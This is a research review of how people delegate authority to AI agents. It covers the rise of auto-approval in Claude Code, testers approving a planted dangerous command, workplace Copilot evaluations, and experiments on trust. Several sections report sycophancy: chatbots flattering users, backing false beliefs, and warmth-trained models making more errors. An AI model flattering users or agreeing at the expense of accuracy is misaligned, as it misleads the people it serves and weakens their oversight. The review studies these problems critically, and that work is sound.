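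Anthropic favours learned trust as the explanation because the use of auto-approve rises gradually. But habits also grow gradually, and an average over many people can rise smoothly even if each person switches auto-approve on suddenly, at different times.

The people at the far end of the curve are also unusual. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 10 of the first group and 15 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. This requires auto-approvers to be about 2.7 times as likely to stay. That is a big difference, but approval requests may be one reason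 the others leave.

Every user began with manual approval, the default Anthropic itself mentions, so those who wanted something else could only move towards more autonomy. New users already auto-approved in about a fifth of their sessions, nearly half the rate of the most experienced users. They can't have based this choice on long experience with Claude Code, though many had probably used other agents.

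The evidence that the agent itself improved comes mainly from inside Anthropic. Between August and December, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions per session fell by 39%. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users, but customers would have benefited from better models too. People reach their 750th session months after their first, and by then they are often using a better agent.

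Users may also become more skilled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated how well each user understood the task. Claude typically took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Sessions ended in verified success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. Users who got more work from each instruction also got better results, which is consistent with people giving the tool more authority when it is more reliable. However, expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not experience with Claude Code, and an expert might still approve all twelve actions one by one.

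### Users approve commands but reject plans

In August 2026 Anthropic published more data on how people respond to Claude Code's requests. Users approve 97% of requests for a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a hundred were unwanted, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%, and someone who never read anything would approve 100%. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Most mistakes may also be reversible. In the February study's sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

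The rejected plans show that users object, at least when they have an opinion about what the agent should do. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar pattern in their reasons for stepping in. The most common reason, mentioned by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

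Users rejected 39% of plans, but they may not have judged the other 61% independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with a coding agent on a policy recommendation. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This shows that people can follow an agent closely even on questions they are trained to answer, although the analysts weren't accepting errors, since both options were defensible.

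### A dangerous command among routine ones

Refusal rates would be more informative if researchers knew which requests should be refused. For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which ran the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

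The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. People guarding their own code might do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that probably made them more careful than usual.

The stakes were just as low at the start, so they can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Testers may have become tired or bored. They may also have reasonably concluded, after fifty harmless requests in a row, that the next would probably be harmless too. Someone who stops reading for that reason is responding to the agent's record, but still approves the dangerous command. People who click quickly may also get through more requests, so unless the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, the late group may have contained more of them.

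A decline within one session could also come from tiredness rather than habit. The vendor could have tested this by inviting testers back the next day, when they would be rested but should still have any habit they had formed, and planting another dangerous command among the first few requests. A refusal rate of around 17% would point to tiredness, and one of around 5% to habit. The second command would have to differ from the first, and testers couldn't find out in between that the first had been planted.

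An experiment outside Anthropic had a similar result. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond its task. They explicitly approved most of those excessive actions, according to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic used the tester study to argue for asking users for approval less often, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its account of users also shifted between February, when it attributed the rise in auto-approval to growing trust, and August, when it suggested that many users approve requests reflexively. These statements are about different behaviour and could both be right, but both support having fewer approval requests.

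### What users say about their own approvals

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful with requests over time, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably, and 20.6% approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver something, read none of the code. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

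By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking permission, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Most of these rules are very broad. For instance, a rule allowing any Python program lets the agent do almost anything, because the agent can write the program itself. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

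A standing rule such as "Always Allow" may be no more deliberate than a single click of approval. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports how 16 people who use AI agents handle permission requests. Thirteen said they choose "Always Allow" simply to make a request go away, and only three read requests carefully. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a user can give an agent lasting authority to avoid the annoyance of a few seconds' interruption.

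*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, about 28%, the user had turned on auto-approval. The paper attributes this to decision fatigue, since manual approval can mean hundreds of requests per session. But a quarter of all Claude Code sessions start with the checks off. The two figures come from different samples, but they are close enough that the reports alone don't show auto-approval to be more dangerous than manual approval.

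In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or going online, without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference. METR's programmers, most of whom said they read every line, may have paid much less attention to the commands their agents ran. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues point out that approving without close review can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

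The people who have used Claude Code most ask it to wait for approval less often, but developers who know a project best seem to check agents' work more. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) draws on public records of 6,819 accepted code changes by agents. A project's core developers were more deeply involved in reviewing these changes, while occasional contributors tended to accept them even when verification was incomplete.

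Wu and colleagues also asked how independently developers let agents work on each of eleven activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers and differences between activities only 2.1%, leaving most of it unexplained. If people matched an agent's authority to its reliability at each kind of work, the activity would probably matter more. Something about the person seems to matter instead, which could be habit, skill, appetite for risk or enjoyment.

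In the same survey, 72% of developers agreed that agents make coding more enjoyable. Wu and colleagues compared enjoyment with how demanding developers found supervision and how often their agents went wrong, but not with how much autonomy developers gave their agents. Their data could be used to test whether, among developers who report equally frequent errors, those who enjoy their agents more also let them work more independently. The errors would still be self-reported, but this test would be more direct than one using Anthropic's records because it would cover enjoyment, errors and autonomy for the same people.

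### When the default changes

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. People who had already set a different default kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. It notified everyone else of the change. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as it stood in early December, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and VS Code on every plan.

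The agent switched users who had never opened the settings from approving each action to auto-approve, so trust, habit and enjoyment could affect only whether they kept the new mode.

The change also makes auto-approval harder to read as a sign of trust. In February, a user on auto-approve had usually turned it on, but now turning it off is the more informative choice. If Anthropic redrew its curve for people who joined after August, the curve would probably start high, and it might even fall with experience as cautious users found the setting for manual approval.

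Researchers with access to the records could use the change to measure how much the default matters. Suppose 40% of new Team users chose some form of auto-approval in the weeks before 14 August, and 90% were in auto mode in the weeks after. The two groups would have had about the same experience with the agent, so most of the 50-point difference would come from the default rather than from trust, habit or pleasure. Some of it might come from the software's review of actions, which could reassure people who would never have turned off all checks. A short questionnaire for both groups could show whether enjoyment predicts auto-approval better when people have to turn it on themselves.

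## Experiments that vary how pleasing or how reliable the AI is

People often enjoy an AI agent because it works well, so enjoyment and reliability tend to rise together in surveys and usage records. An experiment can separate them by randomly varying how pleasing or how accurate each person's AI is. Recent experiments vary one or the other, and only those that vary reliability measure delegation. Those that vary pleasantness measure trust and whether people want to use the AI again.

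### Flattery makes an AI seem more capable

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, is a form of pleasantness that researchers can switch on and off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Two of the experiments had already appeared in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

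In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time. Some participants read a reply that sided with the poster, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

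The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattery than after criticism.

| Outcome and scale | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, adviser described as AI or human | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (1–7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1–7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply (1–7) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
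| Trust in the adviser's competence (0–7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Wish to return with similar questions (1–7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The competence ratings matter most here. People rated how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the adviser was after one conversation that told them little about its record. In the imagined disputes, they gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict. This is more direct evidence than the affect heuristic experiments provide that a pleasing AI seems more competent, because people were judging an AI whose advice they had just read.

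Another possible explanation is that people who sincerely think they behaved well have a reason to see an adviser who agrees as a good judge, just as someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 will trust a calculator that gives 56. Cheng and colleagues did not ask how much people enjoyed the conversation, so the data can't separate this explanation from pleasure. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of each difference may therefore come from people giving lower ratings to an AI that criticized them.

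In the second experiment, people trusted the reply's competence 0.56 points more if they believed a human had written it. But flattery shifted their view of the dispute by about the same amount whether they thought the adviser was a human or an AI. People can evidently say they trust an AI less than a human and still let it influence them just as much, which is a problem for surveys that use stated trust to predict delegation.

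The AI in these experiments only gave advice, the lowest level of authority, and participants delegated nothing to it. Their wish to return to the AI concerns whether they would use it again, not how much authority they would give it. The closest measure of behaviour came from letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering advice changed what people wrote, even though they kept full control over the letter.

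### A friendly tone is different from agreement

An assistant can be friendly while telling users they are wrong. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately, making some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. Tone detectably affected only ratings of moral trust, the belief that the adviser has integrity. It did not significantly affect ratings of competence or quality, or the wish to return.

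This result is weak evidence against the idea that people trust an AI's abilities more because it is nice to talk to. An experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.3 points. Participants also read only one reply, and six months with a friendly assistant might have a different effect.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to be warmer while preserving their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

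On average, the warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The increase was smallest on trivia, at 4.9 points, and largest on medical questions, at 8.6. The gap was 11 points when the question included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on curt, neutral versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so further training by itself doesn't explain the errors. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and, with one exception, of broad knowledge, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

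People who choose an AI because it is pleasant may therefore end up with a less accurate one. The two sets of experiments also suggest that this mistake could persist, because warmth training makes a model agree with its users more, and agreement makes people trust an AI's competence. Trust could then rise while accuracy falls. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested models and did not measure users' trust in them, so neither set of experiments tested the whole sequence.

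The problem may also be avoidable. Telling a model to be warm instead of retraining it had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across model generations but has not disappeared.

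### Conversations that people liked and later regretted

Real conversations show how people rate an AI that takes over their judgment, although these users weren't randomly assigned to one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot during one week in December 2025 by whether they could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

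Some users had the chatbot write entire romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them. A person who sends every message exactly as written has in practice let the AI decide what to say, even if the AI formally only gives advice because the person presses "send". The ladder of authority doesn't account for people who keep the final say but never use it.

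Sharma and colleagues then classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a thumbs up more often than average. Users gave a thumbs up much less often than average when they seemed to have acted on the AI's scripts or value judgments, but still more often than average when they had adopted a false belief.

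The method partly explains the low ratings. The software often identified a harmful action by the user's regret, as when someone wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent, and people who regret a message seldom give a thumbs up. The sample also includes only people who chose to rate a conversation. People who want an AI to decide for them may also be the ones who like it when it does. Anthropic stresses that users in these conversations asked what to do and seldom objected to the answer.

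Still, the ratings suggest that people can enjoy handing over a decision and change their minds once they see the result. If developers train a model on user ratings, a thumbs up given before the message is sent rewards the model for pleasing the user, regardless of the result.

### Beliefs about accuracy change slowly

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) varied the AI's accuracy and measured delegation directly. Each of the 240 participants completed 30 tasks, ten each of three kinds. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Before seeing the AI's answer to a task, participants decided whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. Whatever they chose, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated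 how likely the AI was to be right next time. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

People delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate. Each ten-point rise in their estimate of its accuracy was associated with roughly 17% to 20% higher odds of delegating. For someone who would otherwise delegate half the time, that is an increase to about 54%. If the estimate rose from 30% to 90%, that person's rate would rise from 50% to roughly 73%. At a given estimate of the AI's accuracy, people who were more confident in their own ability delegated less.

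This is the clearest evidence that delegation depends on how reliable people think an AI is. It is less certain that delegation depends on how reliable the AI actually is. People delegated more in the two tasks where the AI was more accurate, but every participant got the least accurate AI for grammar and the most accurate for pictures. They may have delegated more picture questions because they found them harder or minded less about handing them over. Rotating the three accuracy levels among the tasks would have separated the effect of accuracy from the effect of the task.

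Biswas and colleagues compared people's estimates with an ideal learner's. After each outcome, an ideal learner changes its estimate by

change = (outcome − current estimate) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of outcomes seen so far. The number n₀ measures how firmly the person held their first opinion, counted in imagined earlier outcomes. Biswas and colleagues worked out n₀ by asking people in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate.

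Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 60% and an n₀ of 5, then sees the AI fail. The ideal change is (0 − 0.6) / 6, or −10 points, which lowers the estimate to 50%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would put this person at 55%. After ten tasks with an AI that is right three times, an ideal learner would be at 40%, while someone who moved half as far each time would be at 50%, further above the true 30%. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, the ideal learner would reach 80% and the slower one only 70%. Slow learning therefore leads people to rely too much on bad systems and too little on good ones.

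Other research suggests that people overreact to mistakes. Biswas and colleagues cite work on algorithm aversion, in which people who see an algorithm make a few errors avoid it even though it still performs better than they do. The settings may explain the difference, since having to report a number after every answer could encourage small adjustments, while someone who has just lost money through an AI's mistake may stop using it altogether.

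Participants also carried their beliefs over from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. Some carry-over seems reasonable, since a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, but here it could mislead. Someone who ended the picture questions at 85% instead of 45% would start the grammar task about 12 points higher, although the AI was wrong there 70% of the time. The same could happen with an assistant whose code visibly works but whose legal advice is hard to check.

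Before participants had seen the AI do anything, those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation estimated its accuracy about eight points higher. Biswas and colleagues did not measure enjoyment, so some of the apparent trust in these estimates could be fondness for AI.

### Delegating unseen and accepting a visible answer

Delegating a question without seeing the AI's answer resembles auto-approve on the ladder of authority, because the person has to rely on their general opinion of the AI. Seeing the answer first is more like approving each action, because the person can also judge the answer itself.

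Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how the same people decide whether to delegate to an AI before seeing its answer and whether to adopt an answer they can see. In 24 matches of a question-answering game, 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents and made 387 decisions of the first kind and 1,440 of the second. The teams did better than either the humans or the AI alone. Players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion and over-relied on misleading ones in 1.5% of cases.

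These experts made few mistakes, and they made more of them by ignoring the AI than by following it. By contrast, most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. But the experts knew the subject, were trying to win, and had chosen a game that consists of judging answers. Someone approving one routine request after another has none of these advantages.

The players did much worse when an AI suggestion matched a wrong answer they already had in mind. Under-reliance on correct suggestions then rose to 60.7%. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The agreement concerned a fact and not the player's character, yet it still made people keep a wrong answer. This suggests that some of the trust produced in the flattery experiments may come from agreement rather than compliments, and would remain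 if the conversation gave no pleasure.

The AI's stated confidence didn't help much either, because it was hardly better than chance at showing who was right when players and the AI disagreed. In those cases, its confidence was no reason to give it more authority, though a confident agent may be reassuring to work with.

### When feedback corrects delegation

Feedback can correct how much people delegate to AI if they learn about errors soon, see enough of them, and can tell which decision caused them. The studies differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

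| Situation | When people learn of an error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a simulated AI | Immediately after each answer | Estimates moved in the right direction, about half as far as they should |
| Messages sent as the AI wrote them | After sending | Ratings fell below average |
| False beliefs that the AI supported | Late or never | Ratings stayed above average |
| Flattering advice about a dispute | Not before rating the AI | Trust and the wish to return rose |

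Biswas and colleagues gave participants far better feedback than most users get, showing them the correct answer every time, even when they had not delegated the task. In ordinary use, people learn nothing about the AI from tasks they keep, and may learn nothing from tasks they delegate without checking. Users also get less feedback as they give the AI more authority. If they approve each action, they have a chance to see a bad one, but on auto-approve they notice only the errors that cause visible trouble.

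Rare errors are hard to learn from even with perfect feedback. An AI that is right 30% of the time makes about seven mistakes in ten tasks, so its user soon learns that it is unreliable. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its actions, a user has to check about 300 actions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If the user checks only one action in ten, the agent has to take about 3,000 actions before the user has that chance.

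A person who sends a harsh message and loses a friend gets very clear feedback, but only after the harm is done, and they may not get it again. They might also blame the friend, especially if the AI had told them they were in the right. A false belief may never lead to an event that reveals the mistake. Sharma and colleagues report that most users who acted on conspiracy theories the chatbot had supported went on believing them.

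In all of these cases, how pleasing the AI is influences people more easily than how reliable it is, because they feel the pleasure immediately every time they use it, while evidence about reliability accumulates over many tasks and only if someone checks.

### How the effects compare

The experiments don't allow a direct comparison, because those that varied the AI's pleasantness measured trust rather than delegation. Ibrahim and colleagues found a 7.4-point rise in the AI's errors, which isn't directly comparable to a change in its users.

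Flattery's effect on delegation can be roughly estimated by treating trust in the AI's competence as an estimate of its accuracy. In the live chat, flattery raised trust by 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 7, or about 6% of the scale. If that corresponds to an accuracy estimate six percentage points higher, then by the figures from Biswas and colleagues, someone who delegates half the time would delegate between 52% and 53% of the time.

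A big difference in reliability has a larger effect than flattery. In the earlier example, the slow learner's estimate after ten tasks is 20 points higher with an AI that is right 90% of the time than with one that is right 30% of the time. That would raise delegation from 50% to about 58%. But competing products seldom differ so much. If one AI is right 95% of the time and another 90%, the slow learner's estimates after ten tasks would differ by less than two points on average, compared with six for flattery.

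On these assumptions, one flattering conversation could affect delegation more than a real five-point difference in accuracy. The assumptions favor a large effect from flattery, since they take people's trust after advice about a quarrel to carry over to other tasks and not fade. They also treat the link between people's estimates and their delegation as causal, although people were not randomly assigned their estimates. Pleasantness could plausibly matter more than accuracy when products are about equally good, but only an experiment that varies both could confirm this.

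### An experiment that would separate the two

None of these experiments varies enjoyment itself and then measures how much authority people grant the AI. An experiment that did so could use a simulated office assistant that pays invoices and answers customers. This is feasible, since Wheeler and colleagues describe a study in which 248 people used an AI agent for everyday jobs such as booking flights and making payments.

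Each participant would supervise 40 jobs and lose part of a bonus for every error that got through. Chance would decide whether their assistant was pleasant or plain, and whether it got 80% or 95% of the jobs right. Before each block of ten jobs, they would choose between advice only, approval of each action and auto-approve. The outcome would be the share of jobs they let the assistant do without approval:

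share = α + β₁ × pleasant + β₂ × accurate + β₃ × pleasant × accurate + error

Here "pleasant" and "accurate" are 1 for participants who got that version and 0 for the others. β₁ is the effect of pleasantness when the assistant is less accurate, and β₂ is the effect of accuracy when it is plain. A negative β₃, the most worrying possibility, would mean that people respond less to accuracy when the assistant is pleasant.

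The pleasant version of the assistant shouldn't flatter people, because agreement affects trust for reasons other than pleasure. It also shouldn't rely on a polished interface, which people could reasonably take as a sign of a careful developer. A small game or joke between tasks would be better. Both versions should do the same scripted work, so that making the assistant warmer can't make it less accurate.

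Participants should rate how much fun the assistant is before they first choose its authority, because the choice may itself affect their enjoyment. Nguyen and Nallaperuma (2026), in *Power Calibration and Delegation in Human–Agentic AI Interaction*, propose that an agent's autonomy can make its user feel either rewarded or threatened, depending on how much power the user seems to have left. They should also estimate the assistant's accuracy before each block, which would help to show how pleasantness works:

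| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only accuracy raises authority | People respond to reliability |
| Pleasantness raises authority and estimated accuracy | Liking the assistant makes it seem more competent |
| Pleasantness raises authority but not estimated accuracy | People find checking more annoying when they are enjoying themselves |
| Authority stays high after a switch to the plain version | Habit |

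Measuring the last result requires a second session, perhaps a week later, in which half of the people who had the pleasant assistant switch to the plain one. The experiment would need to be larger than the one by Biswas and colleagues. If the share of unapproved jobs has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between people, about 1,150 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of pleasantness of five points. Detecting a β₃ of the same size would take about four times as many participants.

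Researchers could tell half of the participants about the assistant's errors after each job and the other half only at the end. If pleasantness increased the authority people gave the assistant only in the group told at the end, prompt error reports might be enough to correct the effect. If the increase were the same in both groups, even people who knew how often the pleasant assistant failed would be giving it more authority.

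## Workplaces: satisfaction, measured output and pressure to use AI

The people in these experiments decided how far to rely on an AI. At work, an employer usually picks the tools and limits what those tools may do, and may judge a trial partly by how much staff liked the product. British government departments have evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Staff mostly used it to draft, summarise and search, which is the advice rung of the ladder of authority. The trials are therefore better evidence of whether satisfaction reflects the quality of work than of how people delegate.

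### Three evaluations of the same assistant

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers twelve public bodies whose staff had Copilot for the last three months of 2024. Two of the twelve published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looked at both people's opinions and the quality of their work. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared users with colleagues who had no licence.

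| Evaluation | Licences and responses | Comparison group | Satisfaction | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 licences, 7,115 survey replies | None | 7.7 out of 10; 82% would not want to go back | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences, 300 diaries | 5 people in observed tasks, 6 in interviews | 72% satisfied or very satisfied | From 1.3 hours per written report to a loss of 0.6 hours per scheduling task |
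| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 licences, 1,716 survey replies | 2,535 survey replies | 95% at least somewhat satisfied | 19 minutes a day |

The 26-minute figure comes from a multiple-choice question, and nobody timed the work. Staff picked a range, from under five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts used the midpoint of each range, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes.

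The people who replied were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had not used it at all, whereas about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't reply had saved no time, the average for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but the true average could be well below 26 minutes.

It is also unclear what the 82% would miss. One member of finance staff gave several reasons at once, saying that Copilot had made work "more enjoyable, productive, efficient, and visually powerful". The least satisfied professions also reported the smallest time savings. Either people liked Copilot because it saved them time, or those who liked it overestimated the savings.

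The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this design by also surveying staff without Copilot, but both groups still reported their own time, job satisfaction and quality of work. Its figure of 19 minutes saved is an average of separate estimates for eight tasks, such as writing emails and scheduling meetings. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, but only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour, so the answers can hardly be an accurate record of the time saved.

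The department's results changed substantially when its analysts adjusted for interest in AI. After adjusting for things like age, grade and type of job, they estimated that users saved 11 minutes. When they also adjusted for interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19. They suggest that keen people may spend longer on such tasks anyway, for instance because they like to polish their emails. Adjusting for interest also cut the gap in job satisfaction between users and non-users from 0.67 to 0.58 points on a seven-point scale, and adjusting for experience with AI tools cut it to 0.56. Adjusting for another question about attitudes could change the estimates again.

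### Liking the output and checking it

The Department for Business and Trade asked Copilot licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department then made a correction that the other two evaluations lack, counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the person hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

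Someone who spends half an hour making a newsletter picture with Copilot, and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand, seems to have saved 1.5 hours. But if they would never have made a picture without Copilot, the picture added half an hour to their work. Correcting for such extra tasks turned the average saving of 1.5 hours on image tasks into a loss of 0.5 hours, and cut the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. The correction could be too harsh, because some of the extra tasks may have been worth doing, but it removes savings on unneeded work, which people may well have enjoyed.

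The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot / without | Quality with Copilot / without | Minutes with Copilot / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 | 10:47 / 18:30 |
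| Summarising two reports | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 | 12:37 / 41:34 |
| Writing an email | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 |

The department advises caution because each figure is an average for two or three people, so one person who was bad at Excel could account for the result in the first row. But these were the only tasks in the three evaluations where someone other than the user judged the work.

In the diaries, people were satisfied with Copilot in only 54% of slide tasks, and the slides made in the observed tasks were poor. For data analysis, they were satisfied at least 74% of the time, although the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate than non-users. A likely reason is that wrong totals are harder to notice than clumsy slides. If so, satisfaction is least informative for work whose errors are hard to spot, where an unattended agent could also do damage for longest. The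 department concludes that bias had little effect on the diaries because the observed tasks showed similar trends. That holds for summaries and emails but not for the Excel task, where its findings conflict.

The evaluation found no robust evidence that saved time led to higher productivity. The department says that measuring productivity wasn't a key aim and that it collected little data on it, so the evaluation doesn't show that productivity stayed flat. Its usage records suggest that any effect was small. Licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, saving 26 minutes a day would require each action to save about 23 minutes. The department warns against comparing its results with other departments', and staff elsewhere may have used Copilot much more.

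In the diaries, staff recorded for every task how satisfied they were with the output, whether they used it and whether they checked it. An analyst could therefore test whether the same person checks less on the tasks where they are most satisfied with Copilot's output. The published results break down satisfaction and checking by type of task but don't relate the two. In interviews, some users admitted that they might not check thoroughly when they weren't going to share the output, which is reasonable because a mistake in private notes usually does little harm.

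### A better mood and better work at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of keen volunteers by assigning AI at random. They ran a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in which employees spent a day developing ideas for real products. The employees worked alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. The journal version covers 791 people. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI, and the employees rated their own emotions before and after the task.

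The table gives differences from people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations. Positive emotions are enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and negative ones are anxiety, frustration and distress.

| Group | Quality of proposal | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Alone with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
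| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 |

AI improved both mood and output, so a manager who relied on mood alone would have correctly concluded that average quality had risen. People may have felt better because the tool was helping their work go well.

Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Random picks would be right 20% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that an AI's approval may have weakened people's judgment, or that people knew ideas less well when an AI had helped produce them. AI users still had better proposals, because their ideas were better to begin with.

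Despite their good mood, AI users were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. This is some evidence against the idea that enjoying a tool makes people rate its output more highly, although these users were judging work they had produced with AI and may have felt that less of it was their own.

AI users who came to expect more AI use in future also reported a better mood, by 0.68 standard deviations for each extra point of expected use. Among people who had no AI that day, the link was weaker (0.30) and of borderline significance. Part of the link must therefore come from something other than enjoying the tool, such as general optimism.

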